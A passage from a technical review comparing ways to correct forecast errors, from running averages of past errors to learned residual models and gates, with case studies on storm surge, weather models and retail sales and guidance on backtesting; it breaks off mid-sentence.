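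Part of DRiC's gain depends on weaknesses in the base forecasters. The local version reduced the error by 17.7% for PatchTST and by 11.2% for iTransformer. iTransformer rescales every input window to its own level, but the PatchTST model that Fujimoto and Nishi used did not, so some of the correction may only repair shifts in level. They did not test a DRiC that was fitted once and never updated, so it is unclear from their results how much of the improvement comes from updating.

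DRiC made forecasts much worse in one experiment because the standard weather file uses the code −9999 for 81 missing values among about 1.1 million readings. A recursive method can't remove a bad block from its sums, and these codes raised the mean squared error of DRiC's local version to about eight times that of the uncorrected forecast. EPOC's error was more than seven times that of the uncorrected forecast.

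DRiC normally has a guard that prevents this. The guard skips an update when a block's squared error is more than 100 times the recent level for that series, and it limits the size of every correction on the same scale. With the guard, the local version reduced the error on the same file by 7.9%. The guard skipped fewer than 1% of updates, but not all of the skipped updates were harmful. On traffic forecasts from PatchTST, the guard lowered the improvement by 2 percentage points for the local version and 5 for the global one.

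### Error Feedback Calibration: fresh errors as inputs

Error Feedback Calibration (EFC), also from October, reduces the delay by using forecasts as inputs when only some of their outcomes have arrived. Suppose demand at noon is 105, and the forecasts for noon issued one, two and three hours earlier were 104, 102 and 99. The noon reading immediately gives three errors, +1, +3 and +6. With a 96-step horizon, every new observation gives 96 errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) call this list the error diagonal in *Look Back, Correct Forward*.

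EFC learns how each past diagonal related to the complete errors of the forecast issued at the same moment. Its inputs are therefore up to date, and it learns only from forecasts whose errors are fully known. For each series, it stores an $H \times H$ matrix of weights and updates it by recursive least squares (RLS) without forgetting. A small neural network then uses the last eight diagonals to predict the error that the weights miss. EFC scales both corrections by how well earlier versions of them performed on later errors.

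The learned weights are essential. When Yang and colleagues added the diagonal directly to DLinear's weather forecasts, the mean squared error rose by 63%. Adding a whole past error multiplies the mean squared error by $2(1-\rho)$, so this increase implies an average correlation of only about 0.19 between the diagonal and the errors that followed. With learned weights and the neural network, EFC lowered the mean squared error by 18%, from 0.195 to 0.159. Replacing the diagonal with the latest complete set of errors gave 0.164, so using more up-to-date errors reduced the mean squared error by only about 3%.

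The main test used five base forecasters and horizons from 96 to 720 steps on nine datasets, including solar power and exchange rates. The mean squared error fell by 4.2% on average and by 8.4% for DLinear. On solar power, it fell by 17% for DLinear, the result Yang and colleagues highlight, but by only about 2% for iTransformer and about 0.4% for TimeBridge, the two strongest forecasters on that dataset. TimeBridge's mean absolute error on solar power rose slightly.

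Correcting five pretrained forecasters, including Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM, on 92 tasks from a newer benchmark reduced the average scaled error by 4.5%. The error did not fall on 12 to 24 of the tasks, depending on the forecaster.

### How much to forget

Among the three methods, those with more coefficients tended to do best with less forgetting. EPOC has four inputs per regression and did slightly better when its weights halved every 32 blocks (15.4%) than with no forgetting (14.5%). DRiC's local version has 18 inputs and did best with a half-life of 128 blocks, although half-lives from 64 to 512 blocks changed its result by less than half a percentage point. EFC has at least 96 inputs. Across three base forecasters and four datasets, it reduced the error by 9.7% without forgetting and by 5.4% with it, and learning only from a fixed window of recent errors made the forecasts 7% worse.

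The noise formula predicts this order. A half-life of 128 updates is equivalent to having about 370 independent errors. Before any shrinkage, 4 coefficients then add 1% of the noise variance, 18 add 5%, and 96 add 26%. A large correction model therefore needs a long half-life, which makes it slow to adapt when the error pattern changes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in EFC, whose scaling can weaken an outdated correction but can't make the model learn a new one faster.

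### Keeping the old records

Storing past forecasts and outcomes takes more memory than keeping running sums, but it lets a method reweight them later. *ECHO* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) periodically refits a ridge regression on stored records whose outcomes are complete, and each refit gives less weight to records that fit badly. A refit can therefore cut the weight of a corrupted reading stored earlier, whereas in DRiC and EPOC the influence of such a reading can only fade with age. ECHO also looks up similar past situations and moves the forecast towards what followed them. It lowered the mean squared error of five pretrained forecasters on all nine datasets tested, by 9.3% on average.

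ORCA, the method of Dai and colleagues, trains a small residual model on a buffer of past forecasts and their complete errors. In Fujimoto and Nishi's comparison, it reduced mean squared error by 6.1% on average, less than half as much as local DRiC. It made no corrections until its buffer was full, which took 9% to 35% of each test, so its score partly depends on how long the tests were.

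## What comparisons of the two methods show

A fair comparison of an average and a second model applies both to the same forecasts, uses only errors already known when each forecast is issued, and scores both methods on a later period. Few published studies meet all three conditions. A Norwegian study comes close. Its storm surge forecasts already included a correction based on a running average of their errors before researchers trained a second model.

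### Storm surge in Norway

MET Norway forecasts the surge every 12 hours, up to 120 hours ahead, and corrects the forecast at each station using the weighted average of the station's last 120 hourly errors. Tedesco and colleagues studied the errors that remained after this correction at 22 mainland stations. They report in detail on Oscarsborg in the Oslo Fjord, Bergen on the west coast and Andenes in the far north. At all three, the remaining errors were clearly autocorrelated for about ten days. The correlation rose again at lags of around two weeks and just under a month, and they connect these rises with the tides. The errors also depended on the local wind. At Oscarsborg, the surge forecasts were regularly too high for some wind directions and too low for others.

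Tedesco and colleagues tried two further corrections. The simpler one keeps a separate average error for each combination of wind speed and direction. It worked best on a hindcast, a simulation of past surges driven by reconstructed weather instead of weather forecasts. On the hindcast's 66,536 records, it lowered the root mean squared error (RMSE) by 4% at one station and 3% at two others. On the archive of real forecasts, which had only 2,372 records, it improved accuracy by just a few millimetres, less than the gauges' measurement error.

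The second correction uses neural networks to predict the remaining error, with a separate network for each station and each hour up to 60 hours ahead. At Oscarsborg, each network has about 1,550 inputs: water levels, tides, surge forecasts and wind forecasts for five stations, from 24 hours before the forecast origin to 60 hours after it. The water levels are all from the past and the wind forecasts are six hours old, so every input would be available in daily use. The networks were trained on forecasts issued between January 2018 and March 2020, with 30% held out for validation, and tested on the following year.

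| Correction added to MET Norway's average | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average by wind speed and direction | Hindcast | RMSE 3–4% lower at some stations |
| Average by wind speed and direction | Real forecasts | A few millimetres better |
| Neural network, Oscarsborg | Real forecasts | RMSE 36% lower at 1 hour, 9% at 24, 5% at 60 |
| Neural network, Andenes | Real forecasts | RMSE 0.5 cm lower at 10 hours, 1 cm at 60 |
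| Neural network, Bergen | Real forecasts | Almost no gain in the first 24 hours, larger bias |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of under 4% for the wind averages and 36% for the network, but the first figure comes from the hindcast and the second from real forecasts. The network also used about 1,550 inputs, including the latest water levels, while the wind averages used two, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the network or from its inputs. A ridge regression on the same inputs would have helped separate the two, but Tedesco and colleagues don't report one.

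At one hour ahead, a much simpler correction might have done as well. Lowering the RMSE by 36% lowers the mean squared error (MSE) by 59%. Correcting the forecast by a fraction of the latest error would achieve the same if errors one hour apart had a correlation of about 0.77, which is plausible for sea level. MET Norway's average can't take advantage of this correlation because it gives the newest error so little weight. The 36% reduction may therefore be due more to the average responding slowly than to the network predicting errors well.

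The smaller gains at 24 and 60 hours are better evidence for a learned correction. If a correlation of 0.77 faded geometrically, the latest error would be useless that far ahead, so these gains probably come from the wind forecasts or from slower patterns such as tides. The network's gain at Oscarsborg is roughly 1 cm at every lead time, and the percentages shrink largely because the uncorrected error grows.

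The results at Oscarsborg may also overstate how well the network performs. Tedesco and colleagues chose its inputs by how well they worked at that station one hour ahead, the same station and lead time for which they report the 36%. According to the caption of their workflow diagram, they also selected the final model by its error on the test data, which would make the scores too good. They attribute the network's poor result at Bergen to a lack of data from stations farther west, the direction from which Bergen's weather usually arrives. The west coast stations also had the smallest errors before correction.

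The test year contained only 631 forecasts, and Tedesco and colleagues warn that the results depend on how many storms the year brings. Only two surges at Oscarsborg exceeded 60 cm:

- In November 2020, the forecast one hour ahead was 12 cm too high at the peak, and the network reduced the error to 4 cm. The wind averages would have made this forecast worse, because for that wind the forecasts were usually too low.
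- In December, during storm Bella, the forecast was more than 20 cm too low, and the network removed over 10 cm of the error. This time the wind averages pointed in the right direction.

The network helped less with Bella at longer lead times, and a correction that works well only an hour before the peak leaves little time to act.

The November storm also confirms that the minus sign in the paper's correction formula is only a mistake in the write-up. The forecast was 12 cm too high at the peak, an error of −12 cm, so subtracting a negative predicted error would have raised it further. Tedesco and colleagues must have added the predicted error to get the improvement they report.

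Tedesco and colleagues originally planned to train the networks on the long hindcast and use them on the real forecasts. This raised the RMSE, even though both sets of data came from the same ocean model with the same settings. They suspect this happened because the hindcast and the forecasts used different weather inputs and started their runs differently. About two years of errors from real forecasts were therefore more useful to them than a large archive of errors from the hindcast.

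### An AI weather model corrected over 54 years

The forecast in the Norwegian study already included the average, so the test shows only what a second model can add. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, also tested the average by itself. They trained Aurora, a weather model with 1.3 billion parameters, on reconstructed weather from 1959 to 1968, then froze it and had it forecast twice a day from 1969 to 2022. They based each correction only on outcomes that were already available at the time.

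The running average is exponential, with a half-life of seven days in the standard setting. It covers 69 weather fields at 29,040 points on the globe and treats midnight and noon forecasts separately, which makes about four million averages. The full method adds a learned correction that changes with the weather, using small trainable matrices in the model's last layers. The running average then tracks the errors that remain, and a gate sets how much of it to add for each field. The learned part requires access to the model's internal layers, so it can't correct a purchased forecast.

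Xiong and colleagues compared the full method with the running average alone and with six published learning methods. The table gives the change in MSE relative to uncorrected Aurora for forecasts six hours ahead, calculated from the errors they report. The δ-Adapter, which adjusts the model's inputs and outputs with small neural networks, was the best of the six learning methods in every row.

| Field | Running average alone | Best of six learning methods | Full method |
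|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the 500-hectopascal level | −55.8% | −52.0% | −58.7% |
| Temperature 2 m above ground | −21.1% | −5.1% | −23.0% |
| Sea-level pressure | −15.5% | −9.5% | −18.8% |
| Temperature at 850 hectopascals | −5.7% | −7.0% | −8.5% |
| East–west wind at 850 hectopascals | +2.7% | −0.6% | −0.8% |
| North–south wind at 850 hectopascals | +2.9% | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| East–west wind at 10 m | +2.0% | −0.7% | −1.5% |
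| North–south wind at 10 m | +2.3% | −0.8% | −1.3% |

On the first three fields, the running average beat all six learning methods. For temperature near the ground, it removed about four times as much squared error as the best of them, but it made all four wind forecasts worse.

The break-even formula explains this pattern well. With one new error a day and a half-life of seven days, $\alpha$ is about 0.094. The average is as noisy as a plain average of 20 independent errors and adds about 5% of the noise variance to the MSE, so it lowers the MSE only if the squared bias is larger than that. If errors vary independently around a slowly changing bias, the table implies that bias made up about 58% of the MSE for the 500-hectopascal height, 25% for temperature near the ground, 20% for sea-level pressure, 10% for temperature at 850 hectopascals and only 2–3% for the winds.

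A slower average might have helped even with the winds. With a half-life of 30 days, the noise would add only about 1%. If the wind biases last that long, the average would therefore lower the MSE by roughly 1%, slightly more than the best learning method did. Xiong and colleagues used one half-life for all fields. When they tried four half-lives in the full method, seven days was best for 29 of the 69 fields, but 30 or 90 days was best for 36.

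The learning methods probably did poorly on temperature near the ground because its bias differs from place to place. A running average stores one number for each place, while a network that shares its weights across the globe has to infer the local bias from its inputs. Xiong and colleagues also took the methods' settings from the original papers instead of tuning them for weather, which may have put the methods at a disadvantage.

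Compared with the running average alone, the full method lowered the MSE by a further 2.5% for temperature near the ground and 6.5% for the 500-hectopascal height. It lowered the MSE for the winds by about 3.4% relative to the running average, but most of that difference came from avoiding error that the average had added. The gate moved towards adding the whole average for temperature near the ground, but added less than half of it for the winds.

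Which method worked better also depended on the weather. During Typhoons Haiyan and Hagibis, the learned correction improved forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height, while the running average added little improvement or made them worse. Xiong and colleagues examined forecasts of temperature near the ground in four unusual seasons, including the El Niño winter of 1997–98. The running average helped in all four, and in several of them it made up for error that the learned correction had added.

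Two features of the test favour the running average. Xiong and colleagues report results for the average alone only for six-hour forecasts, whose outcomes arrive before the next forecast is due. For three-day forecasts, the average would have to rely on older errors. Aurora's training data also included no weather after 1968, so by the end of the test it was forecasting a climate more than 50 years newer. Its MSE for temperature near the ground rose from about 0.30 to 0.37 squared degrees, while that of the fully corrected forecasts stayed near 0.25. Climate change can't be the only source of bias, because the correction already lowered the error by about a sixth in the earliest period. But a model trained on recent weather would probably have less bias for an average to remove.

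### Pretrained forecasters and outside information

Second models improve forecasts most when they use information about the coming day or week that the base forecaster doesn't have. Wang and colleagues tested this with CRAFTER, their method for building residual models. A search procedure and a language model propose the inputs for the filter and boosted trees described earlier. If no correction helps on held-out data, CRAFTER doesn't change the forecast.

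The correction was tested on six pretrained forecasters and six datasets, using the error in each forecast's total over the horizon as a percentage of actual totals. It reduced this error by an average of 27% for Moirai, 26% for Timer, 15% for Toto, 12.5% for Moirai-2.0, 8.5% for Chronos and 6% for Chronos-2. The larger a forecaster's uncorrected error, the larger the reduction. Uncorrected errors ranged from 43.9% for Moirai down to 31.3% for Chronos-2.

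The worst forecasters gained the most, partly because the corrected forecasts were about equally good. On sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann, the six forecasters' errors ranged from 20% to 40% before correction and from 11% to 14% after. The corrector seems to supply most of the accuracy there, so the gain depends mainly on how bad the original forecast was, as Zhou's theory predicts.

The reductions varied even more between datasets than between forecasters. The next table shows the average reduction across the six forecasters for each dataset, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results for a single random seed. The "supplied inputs" column is for a simpler corrector that uses only information supplied with the dataset, such as promotions.

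| Dataset | Supplied inputs only | Full CRAFTER | Forecasters made worse by CRAFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossmann, drugstore sales | 36% | 49% | 0 of 6 |
| German electricity prices | 15% | 39% | 0 of 6 |
| Rohlik, grocery sales | 9% | 16% | 0 of 6 |
| Favorita, store sales | 1% | 2% | 2 of 6 |
| M5, weekly sales | 0% | 1% | 2 of 6 |
| BizITObs, business operations | −2% | 0% | 3 of 6 |

On M5, the correction barely reduced the error, even though every forecaster was off by about 50%. Wang and colleagues argue that gains are largest where the original error is large. That holds when they compare forecasters on the same dataset, but every forecaster had larger errors on M5 than on Rossmann, and almost none of the M5 error was correctable. A large error doesn't guarantee that a second model will help, because most of the error may be noise.

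CRAFTER's average effect on BizITObs was zero because large improvements and large increases in error cancelled out. It cut the errors of Timer and Moirai by about a quarter, but raised Chronos-2's error from 23.6% to 31.1% and Chronos's from 24.6% to 30.1%. CRAFTER could have left the Chronos-2 and Chronos forecasts unchanged, but the correction had looked useful on the validation data before it failed on the test data.

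The electricity result is large, but it is less certain than it may appear because it comes from a single price series. A second version of CRAFTER, in which the search procedure and the language model share their findings, performed slightly better overall. On electricity prices, however, it left Moirai-2.0 with a corrected error of 50.7%, compared with 38.6% for the first version. The choice of language model also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with DeepSeek-3.4-pro, the first version's average gain for Moirai fell from 27% to 11.5%, while the second version kept a gain of 28%.

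The design gives the corrector an advantage, because it alone received the promotions, renewable generation forecasts and other supplied inputs. On Rossmann, Toto and Moirai-2.0 gained little or nothing from receiving these inputs directly. On the other datasets, receiving them reduced Toto's error by between 0.1% and 5.7%. Moirai-2.0's error changed by about 1% or less on three datasets and rose by 14.5% on Favorita. Withholding the inputs from these two forecasters therefore doesn't explain the corrector's success.

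But they did not run this check on Chronos-2, which was built to use such inputs and was the most accurate forecaster on average without them. The corrector behind the 6% gain for Chronos-2 therefore had information that Chronos-2 did not. Someone who already has Chronos-2 and a list of promotions should try giving the list to Chronos-2 before adding a corrector.

The corrector reduced Moirai's error more than retraining the model without the extra information. When Wang and colleagues retrained all of Moirai's parameters on the electricity prices, its error fell from 73.2% to 60.8%. Applying the corrector to the original model lowered the error to 36.7%.

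The learned patterns also seem to last for a while. Wang and colleagues took the inputs that CRAFTER had chosen in one period and used them to correct forecasts in a later one. In the median case, these inputs worked as well as ones chosen for the later period. Most failures involved the Moirai forecasters, especially on the electricity series.

### The missing baseline

Wang and colleagues don't compare CRAFTER with a plain average of past errors, so it is unclear how much of its gain an average would also have achieved. For example, if Timer's forecasts for Rossmann were too low in nearly every shop, multiplying them all by a single factor estimated from past totals would remove much of the error without decision trees or promotion data.

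Other learned corrections published in 2026 also lack a comparison with a running average of errors. Fujimoto and Nishi compare EPOC with five learned correctors. They later compare DRiC with ten other methods, two of them naive forecasts, but not with a running average. Yang and colleagues also leave the running average out of their tests of EFC.

Some of their other results suggest how much a simple correction could help. The standard version of EPOC reduces the MSE by 15.4%, and a version that must shift all 24 steps of a block by the same amount reduces it by 11.1%. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore comes from shifting the level, which an average of recent errors can also do. In EFC's test on weather data, a learned correction that uses only the latest error lowers the MSE by 12.3%, two thirds of the full method's 18.5%.

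Neither result proves that an average would do as well, because both corrections used regression to set the weight on past errors. That step can be essential, since adding unweighted errors to the same weather forecasts made them worse. A fair simple baseline would at least have to shrink the average toward zero and tune how far back it extends.

The two naive forecasts in the DRiC tests are informative baselines. One repeats the values from the same time on the previous day. Blending it with the original forecast lowered the MSE by 3.7% on average, compared with 5.9% for COSA, which keeps updating an adapter on the forecaster's output. On traffic forecasts from PatchTST, the blend matched DRiC's smaller local version, with both lowering the MSE by about 7.5%.

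The audit by Fentazi and colleagues included an exponential average. Keeping a separate average for each time of day would avoid the six-hour mismatch that caused one of the exponential average's worst results, and would be a stronger baseline for judging the learned methods.

Published rankings of the learned methods also do not reliably show which will work best on a new forecaster. The δ-Adapter was the best of the six learning methods on Aurora's eight main weather fields, where ELF had almost no effect. In the EPOC tests, ELF lowered the MSE by 19.3%, more than any other method, and the δ-Adapter came last with 6.7%. The two comparisons used different data, base forecasters and settings. ELF's own forecast may improve a small model's forecasts of electricity readings but adds little to a large weather model's forecasts six hours ahead.

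Among the learned methods, simpler ones also did well against more complex ones. EPOC stores about 6 kilobytes between forecasts and the δ-Adapter about 22 megabytes, yet EPOC had the lower MSE in 84 of 96 conditions. In the DRiC tests, the two most accurate methods on average, DRiC and ELF, both use linear regressions with exact solutions. The best method trained by gradient steps, FAC, reduced the MSE by 8.5%, compared with 14.6% for DRiC. The sensible next step after averaging recent errors is therefore usually a small regression, with a neural network only if the regression clearly leaves predictable error uncorrected.

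Anyone with an archive of forecasts and outcomes can easily run the missing comparison. It needs to include at least the uncorrected forecast and three simple corrections: an average of recent errors with a tuned memory, separate averages for one or two obvious groups, and a fraction of the latest known error. If a learned model of the error beats only the uncorrected forecast, the extra work it takes isn't yet justified.

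### Which method suits which situation

Most of the recommendations below rest on one or two studies, so they are better used as suggestions for what to test first than as fixed rules.

| Situation | Method favoured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each place or product has its own lasting bias, and errors mature quickly | Running average for each one | For temperature near the ground, Xiong and colleagues cut the MSE by 21% with an average and 5% with the best of six learning methods |
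| The bias is small compared with the noise | A slower average, or no correction | A seven-day average made all four of Xiong and colleagues' main wind fields 2–3% worse |
| The level has just shifted and few errors have matured since | Short average | In Clements and Hendry's wage forecasts, the average of four errors beat the last error alone at every horizon shown |
| The horizon is short and neighbouring errors are strongly correlated | A fraction of the latest error, then a small regression | Adding half the last error improved three of four series in Liu and Vasnev's survey tests when that error was known in time |
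| The direction of the error depends on a known group | Separate correction for each group | Fildes and colleagues' regressions for upward and downward adjustments beat the managers' forecasts in all four groups |
| Known future events matter and the forecaster can't use them | Residual model with those inputs | Wang and colleagues cut the error by 49% on drugstore sales |
| Errors depend on forecast conditions such as wind, a day or more ahead | Residual model, with modest expectations | Tedesco and colleagues gained 9% at 24 hours in the Oslo Fjord and almost nothing in Bergen |
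| Errors have a lasting part and a part that changes with conditions | Average and residual model together | The combination had the lowest error on all eight of Xiong and colleagues' main fields |
| The record is short and the candidate model is flexible | Average, or a regression with few inputs | Taskaya-Temizel and Casey's network, with about 60 weights and fewer than 60 examples, made the retail forecasts worse |
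| Neither past errors nor known inputs predict the next error | No correction | On M5, Wang and colleagues gained about 1% on average and made two of six forecasters worse |

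## Deciding whether to apply the correction

A correction that worked on past errors can make the next forecasts worse. Xie and colleagues measured this risk by using one corrector in several ways. One version corrected every forecast, and another corrected only where doing so had reduced the error in a validation period set aside for this purpose. The table gives the MSE for two base forecasters, DLinear and the neural network TimesNet. The figure in brackets is the "non-degradation rate", the share of variable-horizon combinations in which the corrected forecast is no worse than the original.

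| Setting | Original | Corrected everywhere | Selective, linear part only | Selective, full corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 steps, DLinear | 0.396 | 0.467 (8%) | 0.394 (98%) | 0.378 (80%) |
| ETTh1, 336 steps, DLinear | 0.487 | 0.633 (11%) | 0.492 (97%) | 0.461 (80%) |
| Weather, 96 steps, TimesNet | 0.169 | 0.180 (34%) | 0.163 (90%) | 0.141 (79%) |

In the first row, correcting everything raised the MSE by 18%, while the full selective version lowered it by 5%. These figures come from a single training run, but the average MSEs over three runs were similar, at 0.494 for correcting everything and 0.379 for the selective version. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because Xie and colleagues report 0.387 for the selective version in the same setting in their main results, an improvement only half as large.

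### Choosing separately for each variable and horizon

The selective method, CRC, combines the linear ridge regression described earlier with a small, capped neural network. For each variable and each step of the horizon, it compares three forecasts on the validation data: the original, the original plus the linear correction, and the original plus both corrections. It also checks that the network's corrections point in the same direction as the errors left by the regression. It selects the forecast with the lowest validation error, or the original if the improvement is below a small margin. These choices then stay fixed. CRAFTER can also leave a forecast unchanged, but CRC can do so for individual variables and steps.

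ETTh1 has seven variables, so a 96-step forecast requires choosing among three options 672 times, once for each variable at each step. The original forecast is always one of the options, so no choice can do worse than the original on the validation data, and the non-degradation rate there is 100% by construction. On new data the rate was 80%, so one choice in five made the forecast worse. With so many choices, some of the selected options inevitably did best on the validation data by luck.

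The non-degradation rate is the share of combinations in which a correction does no harm. It doesn't measure how much the error changes, so it is useful only alongside the error itself. A method that never changes the forecast would score 100%. In the table's second row, the linear version scores 97% but still raises the MSE by about 1%, because the harm in the other 3% of combinations outweighs all the gains.

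Xie and colleagues also tested CRC on seven datasets with four base forecasters each. It lowered the MSE in 26 of the 28 pairs, by as much as 21% for DLinear on road traffic. Both exceptions involved the forecaster TimeXer, whose MSE rose by 0.1% on ETTh2 and 0.8% on ETTm1. These figures are averages over four horizons, and CRC can raise the MSE at one horizon even when it lowers the average. For DLinear on ETTh1, the average MSE fell by 0.5%, but at the longest horizon, 720 steps, it rose by 2.3%.

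### A gate that keeps adjusting

CRC's choices are only as good as the validation period they come from. The gate that Kim and colleagues built keeps revising its choice as outcomes arrive. It issues a weighted average of three candidate forecasts:

- the original forecast;
- the forecast plus a static correction, from a small network fitted once to the base forecaster's errors on the training data;
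- the forecast plus an online correction, from a model fitted to later data and updated as errors mature.

Each candidate $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the weights sum to one. When a forecast's outcomes are complete, the gate computes each candidate's loss $\ell_k$, which is its MSE divided by the original forecaster's MSE on held-out data. It then updates the weights:

$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_k}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_j}}.$$

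The rate $\eta$ is 0.1 throughout. Suppose there are two candidates, the original forecast, which always has a loss of 1.0, and a corrected forecast, which always has a loss of 1.5. Both start with a weight of 50%. Each update multiplies the ratio of the corrected forecast's weight to the original's by $e^{-0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.951$, so one update moves the weights only to 51% for the original and 49% for the corrected forecast. After 20 updates the ratio is $e^{-1} = 0.368$, and the weights are 73% and 27%. If the correction for the next forecast is +4, the gate adds $0.27 \times 4$, or about 1.1. After 60 updates the corrected forecast has a weight of 5%.

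The gate is slow to switch after a long run favoring one forecast, because the weights depend on accumulated losses. After 200 updates like these, the corrected forecast's weight is about 0.005%. If the two losses then swapped, the weights would take another 200 updates to return to 50% each, which is more than six months with one forecast a day. A variant called fixed-share avoids this by giving every candidate a little weight after each update. Kim and colleagues found that it made almost no difference on average at a low sharing rate and was 1.4 percentage points worse at a higher one. However, they compared the rules using each rule's average weights over time, which hides much of the benefit of switching quickly.

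The outcomes of the first 96-step forecast are complete only after 96 steps. The gate can't adjust its weights until then, so the starting weights matter. Kim and colleagues set them with a warm start, which runs the same updates over a separate stretch of held-out data. A two-candidate gate made PatchTST's exchange-rate forecasts 5.8% worse over the whole test without the warm start, but left them unchanged with it.

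### How the gate did on benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested the gate on 28 pairs of datasets and base forecasters, including the pretrained Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM. At a horizon of 96 steps, MSE fell by 4.0% on average, with results ranging from a fall of 11.5% to a rise of 0.15%. By contrast, using only the online correction raised PatchTST's exchange-rate error by 65%.

The static correction was even safer than the gate. It improved all 28 pairs, by 2.2% on average, although it learned from training errors, which are usually a poor guide. A tight cap on the correction helps to explain this: it could move a forecast by at most 0.01 standard deviations of the series on the ETT data, and by at most 0.1 elsewhere. Kim and colleagues attribute the small improvements on the ETT data to shifts in the pattern of errors, but the cap also limited how much the correction could gain there.

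Unlike most recent papers, Kim and colleagues' paper includes a plain average as a comparison. Adding the mean of the last 200 matured errors at the same horizon made all 28 pairs worse, by 18% on average. They conclude that these errors contain no bias that a running mean can remove. The break-even formula suggests that noise in the average caused much of the increase. If there were no bias, averaging about five or six independent errors would cause an 18% increase, and 200 overlapping 96-step forecasts can easily contain no more information than that. They did not test a longer window or adding only part of the average.

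### Load forecasts in seven European zones

The plain average did far better on the load forecasts of European grid operators. The table shows the change in MSE relative to the operator's day-ahead forecast, measured against the provisional load figures. Zones are ordered from the least to the most accurate original forecast.

| Zone | Average of last 200 errors | Static correction | Online correction | Gate |
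|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | −71% | −41% | −57% | −57% |
| Germany | −49% | −25% | −21% | −25% |
| Portugal | −15% | −3% | +1% | −2% |
| Belgium | −4% | +1% | +21% | −0.1% |
| Croatia | −3% | +0.1% | +35% | −0.3% |
| Italy | −8% | −10% | +48% | −10% |
| Denmark | +23% | +1% | +85% | −0.5% |
| Mean | −18% | −11% | +16% | −14% |

Another correction, fitted once to held-out data and never updated, raised the error in Denmark by 102%. Only the gate improved every zone, but the average beat the gate in five of the seven zones and had the better mean. A user who cares about total error across zones might therefore prefer the average, while one who can't let any zone's forecast get noticeably worse needs the gate.

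A correction that does well in a validation period can still make later forecasts worse, as happened in Denmark. When Kim and colleagues added the average to the gate as a fourth candidate, it started with 60% of the weight for Denmark because it had done so well on that zone's held-out data. The gate soon cut that weight to almost nothing, but the early forecasts still left Denmark 5% worse over the whole test, even as the mean improvement across zones rose to 21%. Someone choosing between the original and the average on the same held-out data would probably have chosen the average for Denmark too.

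An exponential average with a half-life of 100 days did much worse there, raising the error by 1,441%. That average is about as smooth as the plain one, so ordinary noise can't explain the difference. A few extreme errors or a poor starting value are more likely causes, and either would be a reason to cap the correction.

### What the regret bound promises

The gate's update rule comes with a mathematical guarantee. Over $T$ forecasts with $K$ candidates, its total loss exceeds that of the best single candidate by at most

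$$c\sqrt{T\log K},$$

where $c$ depends on the range of the losses. This excess is called the regret. Divided by $T$, the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so in the long run the gate's average loss can't be much higher than that of the best candidate. The original forecast is one of the candidates, so the same limit applies to the harm the gate can do to it.

The bound doesn't guarantee an improvement, and it allows substantial harm in a short run. With three candidates and losses between 0 and 1, the standard version permits an average excess loss of about 0.023 over 1,000 forecasts. Kim and colleagues note that delayed outcomes roughly multiply $T$ inside the square root by the delay, so a delay of 96 steps raises the permitted excess to about 0.23. Squared errors also have no fixed upper limit. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee the worst result of 0.15%, which was measured on these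 datasets.

Other experiments by Kim and colleagues gave worse results. With DLinear's exchange-rate forecasts at 192 steps, the gate raised the MSE by 23%. The online correction had only 120 forecast origins to learn from, yet it did well in the warm start and began with over 96% of the weight in four of five runs. Most of the increase in error had already occurred by the time the correction's first losses were known.

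Another experiment included a correction that changed quickly as it learned. On the ETTh2 dataset, the combination then performed worse than all four of its candidates, because the gate weighted the new correction by the losses of an earlier version that no longer resembled the one in use. Making the correction learn ten times more slowly solved the problem, but the researchers chose that rate after seeing the test results.

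### Running the acceptance test

Before anyone relies on a corrected forecast, it should pass a test on an archive of real forecasts. A rolling-origin backtest repeats the past in order:

1. Divide the archive by date into a period for fitting the correction, a later one for choosing its settings, and a final one for the test.
2. At each origin in the final period, compute the correction using only the outcomes and data that were available at that moment.
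3. Record the original forecast, the forecast corrected by a plain average, and the forecast corrected by the learned model.
4. Move to the next origin, update the corrections with any newly matured errors, and repeat.

A learned correction has to beat both the original forecast and a correction based on the average of recent errors. It is also worth comparing with a naive forecast, such as last week's value. Guo (2026), in *RAEGL*, tested corrections to a forecaster of countries' energy intensity, and predicting no change was slightly more accurate than that forecaster.

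Forecasters should set the minimum worthwhile gain before running the test. Guo simulated 720 cases, each with a correction selected on one period. The check required this correction to achieve a minimum gain on a later period. Applying the correction without the check did harm in 42.1% of cases. The check lowered that to 18.5%, but missed a useful correction in about a quarter of cases. Adding a significance test and requiring improvement in every year changed only two decisions, both for the worse.

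Most of the remaining harm was unavoidable. In 120 of the 133 harmful cases, the correction worked until the decision and then the pattern reversed. Until then, the data looked exactly like data from cases where the pattern continued, so no rule could have told the two apart. Excluding these 120 cases, the check reduced the share of applied corrections that did harm from 31% to 6%. Guo chose how often reversals occurred, so the overall rates are weak evidence about real forecasts, but the same limit applies to any test on past data, including CRC's validation and the gate's warm start.

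### Is the gain larger than chance?

The Diebold–Mariano test asks whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance. For each forecast in the backtest, let $d_t$ be the squared error of the reference forecast minus that of the corrected one, so that a positive value favours the correction. With $P$ forecasts, the test statistic is

$$\mathrm{DM} = \sqrt{P}\,\frac{\bar{d}}{\hat{\sigma}},$$

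where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference and $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the differences, adjusted for autocorrelation. In a large sample, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose a correction lowers the squared error by 5 on average over 100 forecasts, and the differences in squared error have a standard deviation of 30. If the differences are independent, the statistic is $10 \times 5/30 = 1.67$, which isn't significant. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment used earlier for the mean error raises $\hat{\sigma}$ to about 52, and the statistic falls to 0.96.

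The standard test is too generous when the record is short and the horizon long. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts. A test at the 5% level should declare a difference in 5% of such cases, but with 75 forecasts looking 12 steps ahead, the original version did so in 16%. A common small-sample correction multiplies the statistic by

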